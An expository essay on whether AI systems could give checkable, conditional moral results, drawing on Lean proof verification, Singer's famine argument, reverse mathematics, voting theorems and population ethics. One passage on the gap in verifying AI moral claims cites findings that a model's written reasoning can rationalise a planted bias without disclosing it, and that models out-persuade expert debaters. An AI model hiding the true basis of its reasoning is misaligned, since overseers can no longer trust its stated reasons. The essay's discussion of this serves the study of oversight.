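# Reverse mathematics and argument mapping as models for conditional results in ethics

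## What is a conditional moral result, and what problem would it solve?

A conditional moral result is a checked statement that certain premises entail a moral conclusion. Whoever states one does not claim that the premises are true. "If all cruelty to animals is wrong, and factory farming is cruelty to animals, then factory farming is wrong" has this form, and someone who doubts that factory farming is cruel can still agree with the whole sentence.

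Mathematical results are conditional, since every theorem holds relative to some axioms. Reverse mathematics, a branch of logic, finds out which axioms a given theorem requires. Argument mapping is a less formal method in which people diagram the premises that a conclusion rests on. Together they suggest a way to use AI in ethics. An AI system would produce conditional moral results, a machine would check the inference, and people would judge only the premises. The idea is attractive because people can now check some very hard mathematical claims made by an AI, but have no comparable way to check its moral claims.

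### Checking a theorem and checking a moral claim

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how closely the count of prime numbers follows a simple formula, and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code. Nobody could have read that in a day, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

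They could do so because Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If any step doesn't, the proof fails. People who trust the checker don't have to follow the steps themselves, but they do have to make sure that it checked the right theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts had already vetted, and found that the two matched. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers passed the proof.

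Human understanding of the proof has lagged behind its verification. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own complete check found no errors. His draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, guessed that mathematicians would need years to reconstruct the ideas. He also noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had so far needed a retraction, while several without one had.

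The same division of labour works for less famous results. Garg (2026), in *ECONCSLIB*, describes a library of economics and computation papers in which a language model writes the Lean code, Lean checks the proofs, and people check only whether the formal statements match those in the papers. That last check matters because a program will process a statement even if it is the wrong one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails when all three numbers are zero. Lean also certifies results whether or not they are worth proving; the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that it will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

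Now suppose the same model concludes that people in rich countries act wrongly when they buy new clothes for show instead of giving the money to famine relief. There is no program to check this claim. Asking the model for its reasons may not help much. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) warns that good moral reasoning can be hard to tell from rhetoric that merely justifies, and cites evidence that the best systems are now more persuasive than expert human debaters who have prepared. It also cites a finding that a model's written reasoning can rationalise a bias planted by researchers without mentioning the bias. Having two AI systems debate each other raises a different problem, because researchers need questions with known answers to test whether debate leads to the truth.

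Other fields without proofs at least get feedback. For example, people can grade short-range forecasts and use the grades to decide how far to trust the forecaster on longer ones. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that we never get this kind of feedback in ethics. We can observe that people have come to agree on a moral view, but their agreement doesn't settle whether the view is right.

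The verification gap is the difference between how well people can check an AI's mathematical claims and how well they can check its moral ones. People can still assess moral claims to some extent. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls the answers to philosophical questions "generally unverifiable" but thinks that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. That seems right, but recognising skill isn't enough to check a conclusion, because two very skilled philosophers can defend opposite conclusions, and often do.

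### The part of a moral argument that a machine can check

An argument consists of premises, which it takes as given, and a conclusion they are supposed to support. It is valid if the conclusion cannot be false when all the premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as sound if it is valid and all its premises are actually true. Validity alone doesn't guarantee that any particular line is true, so an argument can be valid with absurd premises. It can also be invalid even though every line, including the conclusion, is true.

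The course notes *Philosophy 112* give an example of the second kind: some ducks are birds; no birds are mammals; therefore no ducks are mammals. All three statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. In an imaginary world where some ducks are birds, other ducks are mammals, and no birds are mammals, both premises hold and the conclusion is false. Such a situation is called a countermodel, and programs called countermodel finders search for them automatically, typically by trying out very small imaginary worlds. Finding a countermodel proves that an argument is invalid, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is valid, since the search may have stopped too early. To establish validity, one wants a proof that a proof assistant has checked.

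A conditional moral result claims that a moral argument is valid but leaves open whether it is sound. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is conditional in the same sense. Rubinstein's list of what the theorem depends on contains only Lean's three standard axioms. Hardly any mathematician worries about those axioms, so people drop the "if" and call the hypothesis proved. The list for a moral argument would include some moral principles that reasonable people dispute.

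### Singer's argument for aid

The philosopher Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, gave one of the best-known arguments in modern ethics. He wrote it in November 1971, when war, a cyclone and poverty had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. It suits the present purpose because Singer himself presents it conditionally. He says that he will make his assumptions explicit and hopes that anyone who accepts them will accept his conclusion, and he tells readers who don't think death by starvation is bad that they can stop reading. Slightly tidied, the argument runs:

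1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money to famine relief.
3. They spend some of their money on things, such as clothes for show, that they could give up without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
4. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.

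Conclusion: people in rich countries ought to give that money to famine relief.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose a buyer wants a coat only to look well dressed. By premise 2, donating the price of the coat would prevent some suffering or death, which is bad by premise 1. By premise 3, going without the coat sacrifices nothing of comparable importance. The buyer can therefore prevent something bad without a comparable sacrifice, so by premise 4 the buyer ought to give the money.

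The argument's one weak point is the phrase "do it" in premise 4, which has to mean making the gift. If it means only preventing the suffering by some means, then the premises leave open that the buyer should spend the money on a different remedy, and the argument needs a further premise that famine relief is the best one available. Singer more or less grants this when he says that anyone who thinks population control would prevent more famine in the long run should support that instead. A human reader overlooks the ambiguity, but someone translating the argument for a proof assistant would have to pick a reading.

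Most of the argument's moral content is in premise 4. Singer supports it with the case of a person who walks past a shallow pond, sees a child drowning, and ought to wade in even though their clothes will get muddy. He interprets "comparable moral importance" broadly enough that doing something wrong in itself counts as a sacrifice, so a reader who thinks theft is always wrong can accept the principle without having to steal for the refugees. But the principle makes no exception for distance or for cases where millions of others could help just as easily. Readers who believe that either of these lessens the obligation have to reject premise 4.

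The essay also contains a failed argument, which Singer attributes to an opponent. The opponent argues that if everyone in my circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, and that there is no reason why I should give more than others in the same circumstances, so I have no obligation to give more than £5. Singer accepts both premises. The countermodel is the world of 1971, in which most people gave nothing. Nobody there had a reason to give more than others in the same position, because all of them ought to have given more than £5. The premises do support the conditional conclusion that if everyone were to give £5, I would have no obligation to give more. This is true, but it doesn't excuse someone whose neighbours aren't giving.

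The valid argument applies again to each further purchase, so it requires people to keep giving until premise 3 is no longer true. That happens at what Singer calls the level of marginal utility, where giving more would cause the giver and the giver's dependents as much suffering as it relieved. Giving to that level would leave the giver not much better off than a Bengali refugee. Most readers balk at this, as Singer knew they would.

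So he also offers a weaker principle, which replaces "comparable moral importance" with "morally significant". Under it, people ought to prevent something *very* bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The *Study Guide* to the essay, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, uses this version of the argument and adjusts the other premises to match. Premise 1 becomes the claim that the suffering is very bad, and premise 3 becomes the claim that many consumer purchases have no moral significance.

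The new principle is weaker because it covers fewer cases. Anyone who holds the strong principle is committed to the weak one, since a sacrifice that has no moral significance can't be comparable in importance to a famine. The reverse doesn't hold. A parent might consider a child's music lessons morally significant but far less important than a stranger's life. This parent would have to give up the lessons to save a stranger under the strong principle but not under the weak one.

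Part of the conclusion survives the change. People still ought to give up the coat, and giving the money is still a duty, where common opinion treats it as charity that one may praise but not demand. Singer thinks that even this much would slow down the consumer society and perhaps end it. The demand to give to the level of marginal utility no longer follows, because one may hold that reducing one's family to that level sacrifices something morally significant. So the duty to give something needs only the weak principle, while the extreme version of the duty needs more. (Whether the first could make do with even less is the sort of question that reverse mathematics answers for theorems.)

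The weaker principle, however, makes premise 3 easier to reject. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* reprints the essay with a later postscript, in which Singer answers the philosopher John Arthur. Singer concedes that people could regard being fashionably dressed as morally significant without being obviously irrational. For them, premise 3 is false in the case of the coat, so the argument no longer applies to it. Under the strong version, they would have to say that the coat matters about as much as a death from hunger, which is much harder to claim seriously. Singer always thought the strong principle correct, and in the postscript he calls the weak one "too weak" because it makes the duty too easy to avoid.

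### The proposal as three claims

The proposal that AI systems should present moral results in conditional form combines three claims, any of which could be false while the other two are true.

1. **A machine can establish what a moral conclusion depends on.** For Singer's argument a careful reader can do this with a pencil. The claim is that machines can do it for arguments too long or too intricate for that, and can show which premises a conclusion needs as well as which ones are enough.

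2. **People judge the premises better than they judge the conclusion.** Singer's essay relies on something like this. He expects readers to find premise 4 nearly uncontroversial and the conclusion outlandish, and he wants them to trust the first reaction. Yet he also warns that the uncontroversial appearance of the principle is deceptive. Someone who agrees to premise 4 while picturing a pond may not have taken in that it applies to every coat. If people are no better at judging premises than conclusions, a checked inference moves the difficulty to a new place and leaves it as large as before.

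3. **Accepting the premises should lead people to accept the conclusion.** Singer says that unless someone rejects his principle or finds a fault in the argument, the conclusion must stand "however strange it appears". But a valid argument only rules out accepting all the premises while denying the conclusion. A reader who feels quite sure that there is nothing wrong with buying a coat can take the same checked result and conclude that premise 4 is false, and no proof assistant will object.

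## How does reverse mathematics find out which axioms a theorem requires?

A proof shows that its axioms are enough for the theorem. It doesn't show that the theorem needs them, since another proof might use weaker axioms. Mathematicians met this problem early with Euclid's parallel postulate, the assumption that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one parallel to that line. The usual proofs of the Pythagorean theorem rely on it. From antiquity until the nineteenth century, people who disliked assuming the postulate tried to derive it from Euclid's other axioms.

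Nineteenth-century mathematicians showed that the parallel postulate can't be derived from the other axioms of geometry by describing countermodels, geometries in which those axioms hold and the postulate fails. The Pythagorean theorem requires the postulate too, because one can prove the postulate from the theorem and the other axioms, so anyone who accepts these is committed to the postulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024) introduces the method with this example. The proof from theorem to axiom is called a reversal, and the other axioms, which the proofs in both directions assume, are called the base theory.

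The logician Harvey Friedman started a research programme on this kind of question with a talk at the 1974 International Congress of Mathematicians in Vancouver. Stephen Simpson and his doctoral students worked through hundreds of theorems from many fields, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s.

### The procedure

To compare theorems from different fields, we need to state them in a common language. Friedman used second-order arithmetic, in which the only objects are the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … and sets of them. Other mathematical objects can be represented by codes. The pair (2, 3), for example, can be coded as (2 + 3)² + 2 = 27. To decode 27, subtract the largest square below it, 25. The remainder, 2, is the first number, and since the square root of 25 is 5, the two numbers add up to 5 and the second is 3. A fraction can be coded as a pair of whole numbers, and a real number as a sequence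 of fractions that get closer and closer to it, so a single set of natural numbers can code a real number. Theorems about the real line then become statements about which sets of natural numbers exist.

The base theory is RCA₀, short for "recursive comprehension axiom". It contains the ordinary rules of arithmetic, a restricted form of mathematical induction, and an axiom about sets. Roughly, the axiom guarantees that a set of numbers exists if a computer program could decide whether any given number belongs to it. The set of primes is one example.

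For a given theorem, the work then has four steps.

1. Translate the theorem into second-order arithmetic.
2. Look for a proof in RCA₀. If there is one, the theorem needs no further axiom. The intermediate value theorem is an example (a continuous curve that starts below zero and ends above it must cross zero). If there seems to be none, look for a countermodel. A good candidate is the imaginary world in which only computable sets exist, because all the axioms of RCA₀ are true there. A theorem that is false in that world has no proof in RCA₀.
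3. Add a set existence axiom to RCA₀ and prove the theorem from it.
4. Take the axiom away, add the theorem to RCA₀ in its place, and prove the axiom. This is the reversal.

If steps 3 and 4 both succeed, the theorem and the axiom are equivalent over RCA₀. Any stronger theory that proves the theorem therefore also proves the axiom.

### The five systems

One might expect every theorem to need its own axiom. In fact a great many theorems are either provable in RCA₀ or equivalent to one of just four axioms. Adding each of the four to RCA₀ gives four further systems, in order of increasing strength:

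| System | What it assumes beyond RCA₀ | An equivalent theorem |
|---|---|---|
| WKL₀ | An infinite tree in which every branching is a choice between 0 and 1 contains an infinite path | Every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded |
| ACA₀ | A set exists if a formula that quantifies only over numbers defines it, even if no program can decide membership | Every bounded sequence of real numbers has a subsequence that converges (Bolzano–Weierstrass) |
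| ATR₀ | One can repeat constructions of the ACA₀ kind along any countable well-ordering, even past infinitely many steps | Of any two countable well-orderings, one matches an initial stretch of the other |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | A set exists if a formula defines it that starts with "for every set of numbers" and otherwise quantifies only over numbers | Every closed set of real numbers consists of a countable set and a perfect set, which is closed and has no isolated points (Cantor–Bendixson) |

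A well-ordering is an ordering in which no chain descends forever. The table simplifies one entry, the Cantor–Bendixson theorem, whose standard equivalence uses ACA₀ rather than RCA₀ as its base theory. The two strongest systems matter mainly to specialists. *Introduction to Reverse Mathematics with Applications* (Hirst 2010) gives the rule of thumb that ACA₀ suffices for undergraduate mathematics.

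### A reversal in full

Hirst also gives a reversal that needs no advanced mathematics. It concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two dots belong to the same connected component if a path of lines leads from one to the other. The theorem is that every graph, including an infinite one with numbered dots, can be split into its components, meaning that some function labels the dots so that two dots share a label exactly when a path connects them.

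ACA₀ is enough to prove this. We can label each dot with the smallest number among the dots it has a path to. A path is a finite list of dots, so a number can code it, and the definition of the labelling quantifies only over numbers.

The reversal uses the known result that the axiom of ACA₀ follows if every one-to-one function *f* from numbers to numbers has a range, meaning that the set of all its values exists. RCA₀ doesn't guarantee that this set exists. To check whether 7 is in the range, someone can compute *f*(0), *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on. If 7 turns up, the answer is yes, but if it hasn't turned up after a million steps, it still might.

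Now build a graph from *f*. For each number *n*, draw two dots, a left one and a right one. For each number *s*, draw one extra dot, compute *f*(*s*), and join the extra dot to both the left and the right dot of that value. If *f*(0) = 2, for instance, the two dots for 2 are now connected through extra dot number 0. A program can decide whether any two dots in this graph have a line between them, so the graph exists according to RCA₀. (That is the point of the extra dots. If one joined the left and right dots directly, deciding whether the line is there would already require knowing the range.)

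Applying the theorem to this graph gives a labelling of the components, and the two dots for *n* share a label exactly when *n* is a value of *f*. A program with access to the labelling can find out whether 7 is in the range by comparing two labels. So the range exists, which is what the shortcut required.

The construction also gives a model of RCA₀ in which the theorem fails. Let *f* list the programs that eventually halt. Turing proved that no program can decide which programs these are. In the model that contains only computable sets, the graph exists but the labelling doesn't, so RCA₀ alone can't prove the theorem. Many reversals began as examples of this kind. In 1949 Ernst Specker constructed a computable, bounded, increasing sequence whose limit no program can compute, and Friedman later used the idea to prove a reversal from convergence theorems to ACA₀.

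### Arrow's theorem and decisive coalitions

Eastaugh (2024), in *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*, applied the method to voting theory, where theorems combine mathematics with conditions that people defend on moral grounds. The most famous of these theorems is Kenneth Arrow's, from 1950. Suppose that a society has to rank at least three options. Each voter ranks them, with ties allowed, and a rule turns the voters' rankings into one ranking for the society. The rule has to work for every possible combination of individual rankings. Arrow considered three conditions on it:

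- **Unanimity.** If every voter prefers one option to another, the society ranks it higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the society ranks two options depends only on how the voters rank those two, wherever they place the others.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter whose strict preferences always become the society's.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all three if the number of voters is finite. This is an impossibility theorem, a proof that several principles, each attractive alone, cannot all hold together. For example, majority voting on each pair of options can fail to produce a ranking, because the library may beat the park, the park may beat the road, and the road may beat the library.

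In 1972 Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained the theorem through decisive coalitions. A coalition is any set of voters, and it is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the society ranks that option higher, whatever the other voters think. By unanimity, the coalition of all voters is decisive and the empty coalition isn't.

A coalition that wins once against everybody else is decisive. Suppose that in one vote only the teachers prefer the library to the park, everyone else prefers the park, and the library wins. By independence, the library beats the park whenever opinion on the two divides this way. Now let the teachers rank the library first, the park second and the road third, while everyone else ranks the park first, the road second and the library third. The library beats the park because opinion on those two divides as before, and the park beats the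 road because everyone prefers it. So the library must rank above the road, although only the teachers prefer it to the road. Repeating the argument covers every pair of options, and similar arguments cover cases in which some of the others agree with the teachers or don't care.

This makes it possible to show that if two coalitions are decisive, so is their overlap. Suppose that the teachers are decisive and the parents are too, and that the voters rank the options like this:

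| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers who are parents | road | library | park |
| Other teachers | library | park | road |
| Other parents | park | road | library |
| Everyone else | park | library | road |

All teachers prefer the library to the park, so the library ranks above the park. All parents prefer the road to the library, so the road ranks above the library and therefore above the park. But only the voters who are both teachers and parents prefer the road to the park. Their preference prevailed over everybody else's, so they are decisive.

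Whenever a society divides into two groups, exactly one is decisive. Suppose the teachers rank the park first, the road second and the library third, while everyone else ranks the library first, the park second and the road third. Everyone prefers the park to the road, so the park ranks above the road. The library must then rank below the park, in which case the teachers have beaten everyone else, or above the road, in which case the others have beaten the teachers. The two groups can't both be decisive, because their overlap is empty.

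Adding members to a decisive coalition also leaves it decisive. Mathematicians call a family of sets with these properties an ultrafilter. Arrow's theorem follows quickly. We can divide a finite society into two groups, keep the decisive one, divide it again, and continue, because the overlap property guarantees that one of the two groups is decisive at every stage. With a million voters, about twenty halvings leave a single person, who is a dictator.

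Eastaugh shows that this whole argument works in RCA₀. The delicate point is whether the set of decisive coalitions exists, since the definition of "decisive" covers all possible votes. But decisiveness spreads, so a single test is enough: let the coalition's members rank one option above another, let everyone else rank them the other way round, and see who wins. A program that can consult the voting rule can run the test, so RCA₀ guarantees that the set exists. Arrow's theorem thus needs no set existence axiom beyond the base theory. Eastaugh also places it in a more elementary system, primitive recursive arithmetic, which many philosophers take to capture reasoning about finite objects alone. (Proof assistants can handle the theorem too, and Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, formalised two proofs of it.)

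### What it costs to escape from Arrow's theorem

The division argument works only because a finite society can't be divided forever. In 1970 Peter Fishburn proved that some rule satisfies all three conditions when there are infinitely many voters. Economists often use infinite societies as idealised models of large economies.

Fishburn's rule needs an ultrafilter in which no single voter is decisive. The society then ranks the library at least as high as the park whenever the coalition of voters who do so belongs to the ultrafilter. Such an ultrafilter is hard to find. If the voters are numbered, either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered voters must be decisive, but nothing about the voters determines which, and the same problem arises for every other division into two infinite groups. For infinite societies of any size, Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the existence of such an ultrafilter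 on every infinite set, which the usual axioms of set theory don't imply without the axiom of choice. That axiom allows one to pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking.

Eastaugh determines more precisely which axioms the theorem requires by restricting it to countable societies. In these societies the voters are numbered, and a countable list of coalitions and possible votes replaces the collection of all conceivable ones. The list includes enough of them for the arguments above to work. Fishburn's theorem for these societies is equivalent to ACA₀.

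The reversal resembles the one for graphs. Given a one-to-one function *h*, each number *n* gets its own vote between the library and the park. Voter number *v* prefers the library if *n* is among the first *v* values of *h*, and otherwise prefers the park. If *n* is a value of *h*, all but finitely many voters prefer the library. A finite coalition can't be decisive under a non-dictatorial rule, because dividing it repeatedly would lead to a dictator, so the remaining voters are decisive and the library wins. If *n* is never a value of *h*, everyone prefers the park and the park wins. The results of the votes therefore determine the range of *h*, and the existence of the range of every one-to-one function implies ACA₀.

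If *h* lists the programs that halt, a program can compute every ballot in this society, but no program can carry out any non-dictatorial rule for it that meets Arrow's other conditions. Some countable societies have computable rules, for example one in which every coalition on the list is either finite or contains all but finitely many voters. The claim that *every* countable infinite society has a rule requires ACA₀. This is a modest assumption by the standards of mathematics, since the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem requires it too and it is far weaker than the axiom of choice, but it does not guarantee a rule that anyone could use to run an election.

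When at least three candidates can win, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that in a finite society only a dictatorial rule is immune to voters who misstate their preferences. In 1977 Elisha Pazner and Eugene Wesley proved that infinite societies have immune rules without a dictator. Eastaugh (2025), in *Strategic voting theorems and reverse mathematics*, reports that for countable societies their theorem is also equivalent to ACA₀. This version of the theorem requires immunity to misstatements by whole coalitions. It is not yet known how it relates to a seemingly weaker version that considers only misstatements by individuals.

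### Ranking the welfare of infinitely many generations

Infinite populations are less far-fetched when they consist of future generations. A stream of welfare is an infinite list of numbers, one for each generation. Economists have long wanted to rank such streams without favouring people who live earlier. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

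Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, examined rankings of welfare streams across generations that satisfy two principles. Equal treatment requires that swapping the welfare of two generations leave a stream equally good. The Pareto principle requires that a stream count as better if at least one generation gains and none loses (the strong form), or if every generation gains (the weak form). Zame also required the ranking to be transitive and complete, where complete means that of any two streams, either one is better or they are equally good. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had proved in 1980 that such rankings exist, but the proof relied on the axiom of choice and didn't produce one.

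Zame showed that this was unavoidable, because every such ranking involves a non-measurable set. A set is measurable if one can assign it a size, or a probability, by approximating it from inside and outside with simpler sets. The argument is easiest for streams of zeros and ones with the strong Pareto principle. Suppose the ranking is measurable and a coin toss for each generation decides whether its welfare is 0 or 1. Equal treatment means that reordering finitely many generations never affects which of two streams is better. The Hewitt–Savage zero-one law implies that an event unaffected by such reordering has probability 0 or 1. Two random streams are equally likely to beat each other, and they can't both win with probability 1. Each therefore wins with probability 0, so they tie with probability 1. Hence some stream *z* ties with almost every stream.

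By the Pareto principle, reversing the first coin toss in every stream that ties with *z* makes each of those streams strictly better or strictly worse, so none of the altered streams ties with *z*. But reversing a fair coin toss doesn't change any probabilities, so the altered streams also make up almost all streams. Almost every stream would then both tie with *z* and not tie with it, which is impossible, so the ranking can't be measurable.

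In 1970, Robert Solovay had already described a world of sets in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The usual axioms of set theory hold in it, along with a weak form of choice that is enough for classical analysis and nearly all of economics. Zame's ranking doesn't exist in that world, so those axioms aren't enough to prove that it exists. The full axiom of choice does imply that it exists. But Zame adds that even with that axiom, nobody can define a particular ranking by a formula and prove that it meets the conditions, so nobody can use the ranking.

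The first theorem in Zame's paper is false. Zame claimed that under equal treatment, with or without the Pareto principle, no ranking puts one stream strictly above the other in more than a negligible share of pairs. In a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen construct a ranking that satisfies both principles but ranks almost all pairs strictly. Zame's proof assumed that if neither of two sets has a measurable part of positive size, their union has none either, which is false for non-measurable sets. The later theorems still hold because their proofs use this assumption only for measurable sets. Referees missed the error, but a proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step.

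Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, independently reached a similar result without using probability. If one colours every pair of natural numbers red or blue, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs the same colour. This is a case of Ramsey's theorem. If one instead colours every infinite set of numbers, the axiom of choice implies that some colouring gives every infinite set infinite subsets of both colours. The red sets in such a colouring form a non-Ramsey set, and there are no non-Ramsey sets in Solovay's world.

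Lauwers builds such a colouring from a ranking of streams. Each infinite set of dates defines two streams. In the first, welfare switches from 0 to 1 at the first date, back to 0 at the second, and so on. The second stream starts switching only at the second date, so from the first date on, exactly one of the two streams has welfare 1 at any time. The set is red if the second stream is better, and blue otherwise. If the set is red, deleting its first date makes the two streams swap roles, except that the worse stream also loses the welfare it had between the first two dates. This loss can't make it the better stream, so the smaller set is blue. If the set is blue, deleting dates in a slightly more complicated way gives a red subset. Every infinite set of dates therefore has infinite subsets of both colours.

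Neither Zame nor Lauwers finds an exact equivalence. Lauwers shows that the existence of the ranking implies the existence of a non-Ramsey set, and that it follows from the existence of an ultrafilter of the kind Fishburn needed. With the ultrafilter, dates take the place of voters. The streams are compared by their total welfare up to each date, and the result that holds on a decisive set of dates determines the ranking. For example, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … is ahead of 0, 1, 0, 1, … at odd dates and level with it at even ones. The first stream is therefore better if the odd dates are decisive and equally good if the even dates are, and again nothing settles which are decisive.

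People who want a usable ranking have to give something up. If they discount, they give up equal treatment. If they use the overtaking criterion, which ranks one stream above another when the first stream's running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount, they give up completeness, because it leaves those two alternating streams unranked.

### When a reversal is informative

A logician can follow the four steps and learn nothing. Every theorem is equivalent to itself, so a logician could adopt Fishburn's theorem as an axiom, prove the theorem and the axiom equivalent, and claim to have found the theorem's exact strength. An equivalence is also uninformative when the base theory is strong enough to prove both statements. For example, Arrow's theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4 over RCA₀, because both are provable there. If Eastaugh had chosen ACA₀ as the base theory, Fishburn's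 theorem for countable societies would also have been equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4.

So the base theory has to be weak enough to leave the theorem open, and other people have to accept it as a starting point. RCA₀ meets both requirements because it corresponds fairly closely to mathematics with computable objects, and because logicians commonly use it, so a result about voting can be compared with one about graphs. Friedman's early base theory allowed unrestricted induction, but Friedman weakened it in 1976 after finding that the equivalences could be proved with less.

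For a reversal to be informative, the axiom also has to mean something apart from the theorem. Long before anyone connected ACA₀ with voting, logicians knew how it relates to the halting problem and that its theorems about numbers alone are exactly those of Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers. Showing that Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to ACA₀ lets them apply this knowledge to the theorem. If every theorem had been equivalent to a different axiom, a reversal would have told them little about the theorem.

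Some theorems match none of the five systems. For example, Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colours is not provable in WKL₀, yet it implies neither the axiom of WKL₀ nor that of ACA₀. A small change in a theorem's wording can also change which system it matches. König's lemma, that an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point contains an infinite path, is equivalent to ACA₀. The version that also assumes a known limit on the number of branches at each point is equivalent to the weaker system WKL₀.

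These studies all measure which sets have to exist, and they mostly take the moral conditions as given. Eastaugh writes unanimity and independence into the definition of a voting rule, so the reversal doesn't show whether a society should want independence or whether a weaker condition would be enough for Arrow's theorem. The work on welfare streams comes a little closer to testing a moral premise. For streams of zeros and ones, Zame notes that the weak Pareto principle allows an explicit ranking that puts the stream of all ones on top and treats all others as equally good. Under the strong principle, no explicit ranking is possible. This comparison holds equal treatment and completeness fixed and varies only the strength of the Pareto principle. Doing the same for moral arguments in general would require moral assumptions that people agree to hold fixed, and it isn't obvious that ethics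 has any.

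## Can a moral argument be taken apart in the same way?

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. It is a natural place to try because philosophers and economists have argued about it with explicit premises and proofs since the 1980s. Much of this work goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

### The mere addition paradox

Parfit compares three populations. The numbers here are only illustrative, and a life at level 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

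| Population | Members | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at level 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| A+ | The same 1,000 people at level 100, and 1,000 others at level 60 | 80 | 160,000 |
| B | 2,000 people at level 81 | 81 | 162,000 |

Parfit calls the step from A to A+ mere addition, because the extra people have lives worth living and their existence harms nobody. Three judgements seem plausible:

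- **P0.** A is better than B, since everyone in A has a much better life.
- **P1.** A+ is at least as good as A, since adding lives worth living can't make a population worse.
- **P2.** B is better than A+, since it has equally many people, a higher average, a higher total and no inequality.

Suppose that "at least as good as" is transitive: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. B is at least as good as A+ by P2, and A+ is at least as good as A by P1, so B is at least as good as A. But A is better than B by P0, so B is not at least as good as A. Given transitivity, the three judgements cannot all be true.

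The weaker assumption that only "better than" is transitive also leads to a contradiction. A is better than B and B is better than A+, so A is better than A+, which P1 rules out. The argument works even with Parfit's own wording of P1, quoted in *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018), on which A+ is merely "not worse than" A. The same paper objects that nobody can quantify quality of life, and that Parfit's diagrams of taller and shorter populations are therefore meaningless. But the contradiction depends only on three comparisons, not on the diagrams or the numbers in the table, and anyone who accepts transitivity has to reject one of the comparisons.

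Suppose someone rejects P0 and says that B is better than A. The same reasoning then applies to B. Adding some worse-off people and leveling everyone out gives a still larger population C that is better than B. Enough repetitions lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, implies this directly. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, while 1.1 trillion people at level 1 have a total of 1.1 trillion.

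The philosopher Larry Temkin suggested keeping all three judgements and giving up transitivity.

### Which properties of "better than" keep the paradox

*Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller 2024) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to find out how much of transitivity Temkin's solution has to give up. In its formalisation, each population can exist in several possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and a betterness relation ranks these worlds. Population A is at least as good as population B if, supposing that one of the two exists, A is permissible. A is better than B if, in addition, B is impermissible. Roughly, a population is permissible if it exists in at least one of the best worlds.

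Logicians disagree about what "best" means here, and Parent and Benzmüller tried three readings:

- **Optimality.** A world is best in a set if it is at least as good as every world in the set.
- **Maximality.** A world is best in a set if no world in the set is better. If two worlds are incomparable, both can be maximal although neither is optimal.
- **Lewis's rule.** The philosopher David Lewis wanted to allow for sets in which every world has a better one, so that none is best. For two populations that exclude each other, his rule makes A at least as good as B if, for every world with B, some world with A is at least as good.

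They also varied the properties of the ranking of worlds. Quasi-transitivity requires only that "better than" be transitive, so "equally good" need not be. An interval order is a complete ranking in which one can picture each world's value as a range, with one world better than another only if its whole range is higher. This allows for differences too small to matter. Acyclicity rules out only circles in which each world is better than the next. For each combination, Isabelle's tool Sledgehammer tried to derive a contradiction from P0, P1 and P2, and its countermodel finder Nitpick looked for a model in which all three hold. The paradox fared as follows:

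| Ranking of worlds | Optimality | Maximality | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | disappears | disappears | disappears |
| Transitive and complete | remains | remains | remains |
| Transitive | remains | remains if there are finitely many worlds | remains |
| Interval order | remains | remains | remains |
| Quasi-transitive | disappears | remains if there are finitely many worlds | disappears |
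| Acyclic | disappears | disappears | disappears |

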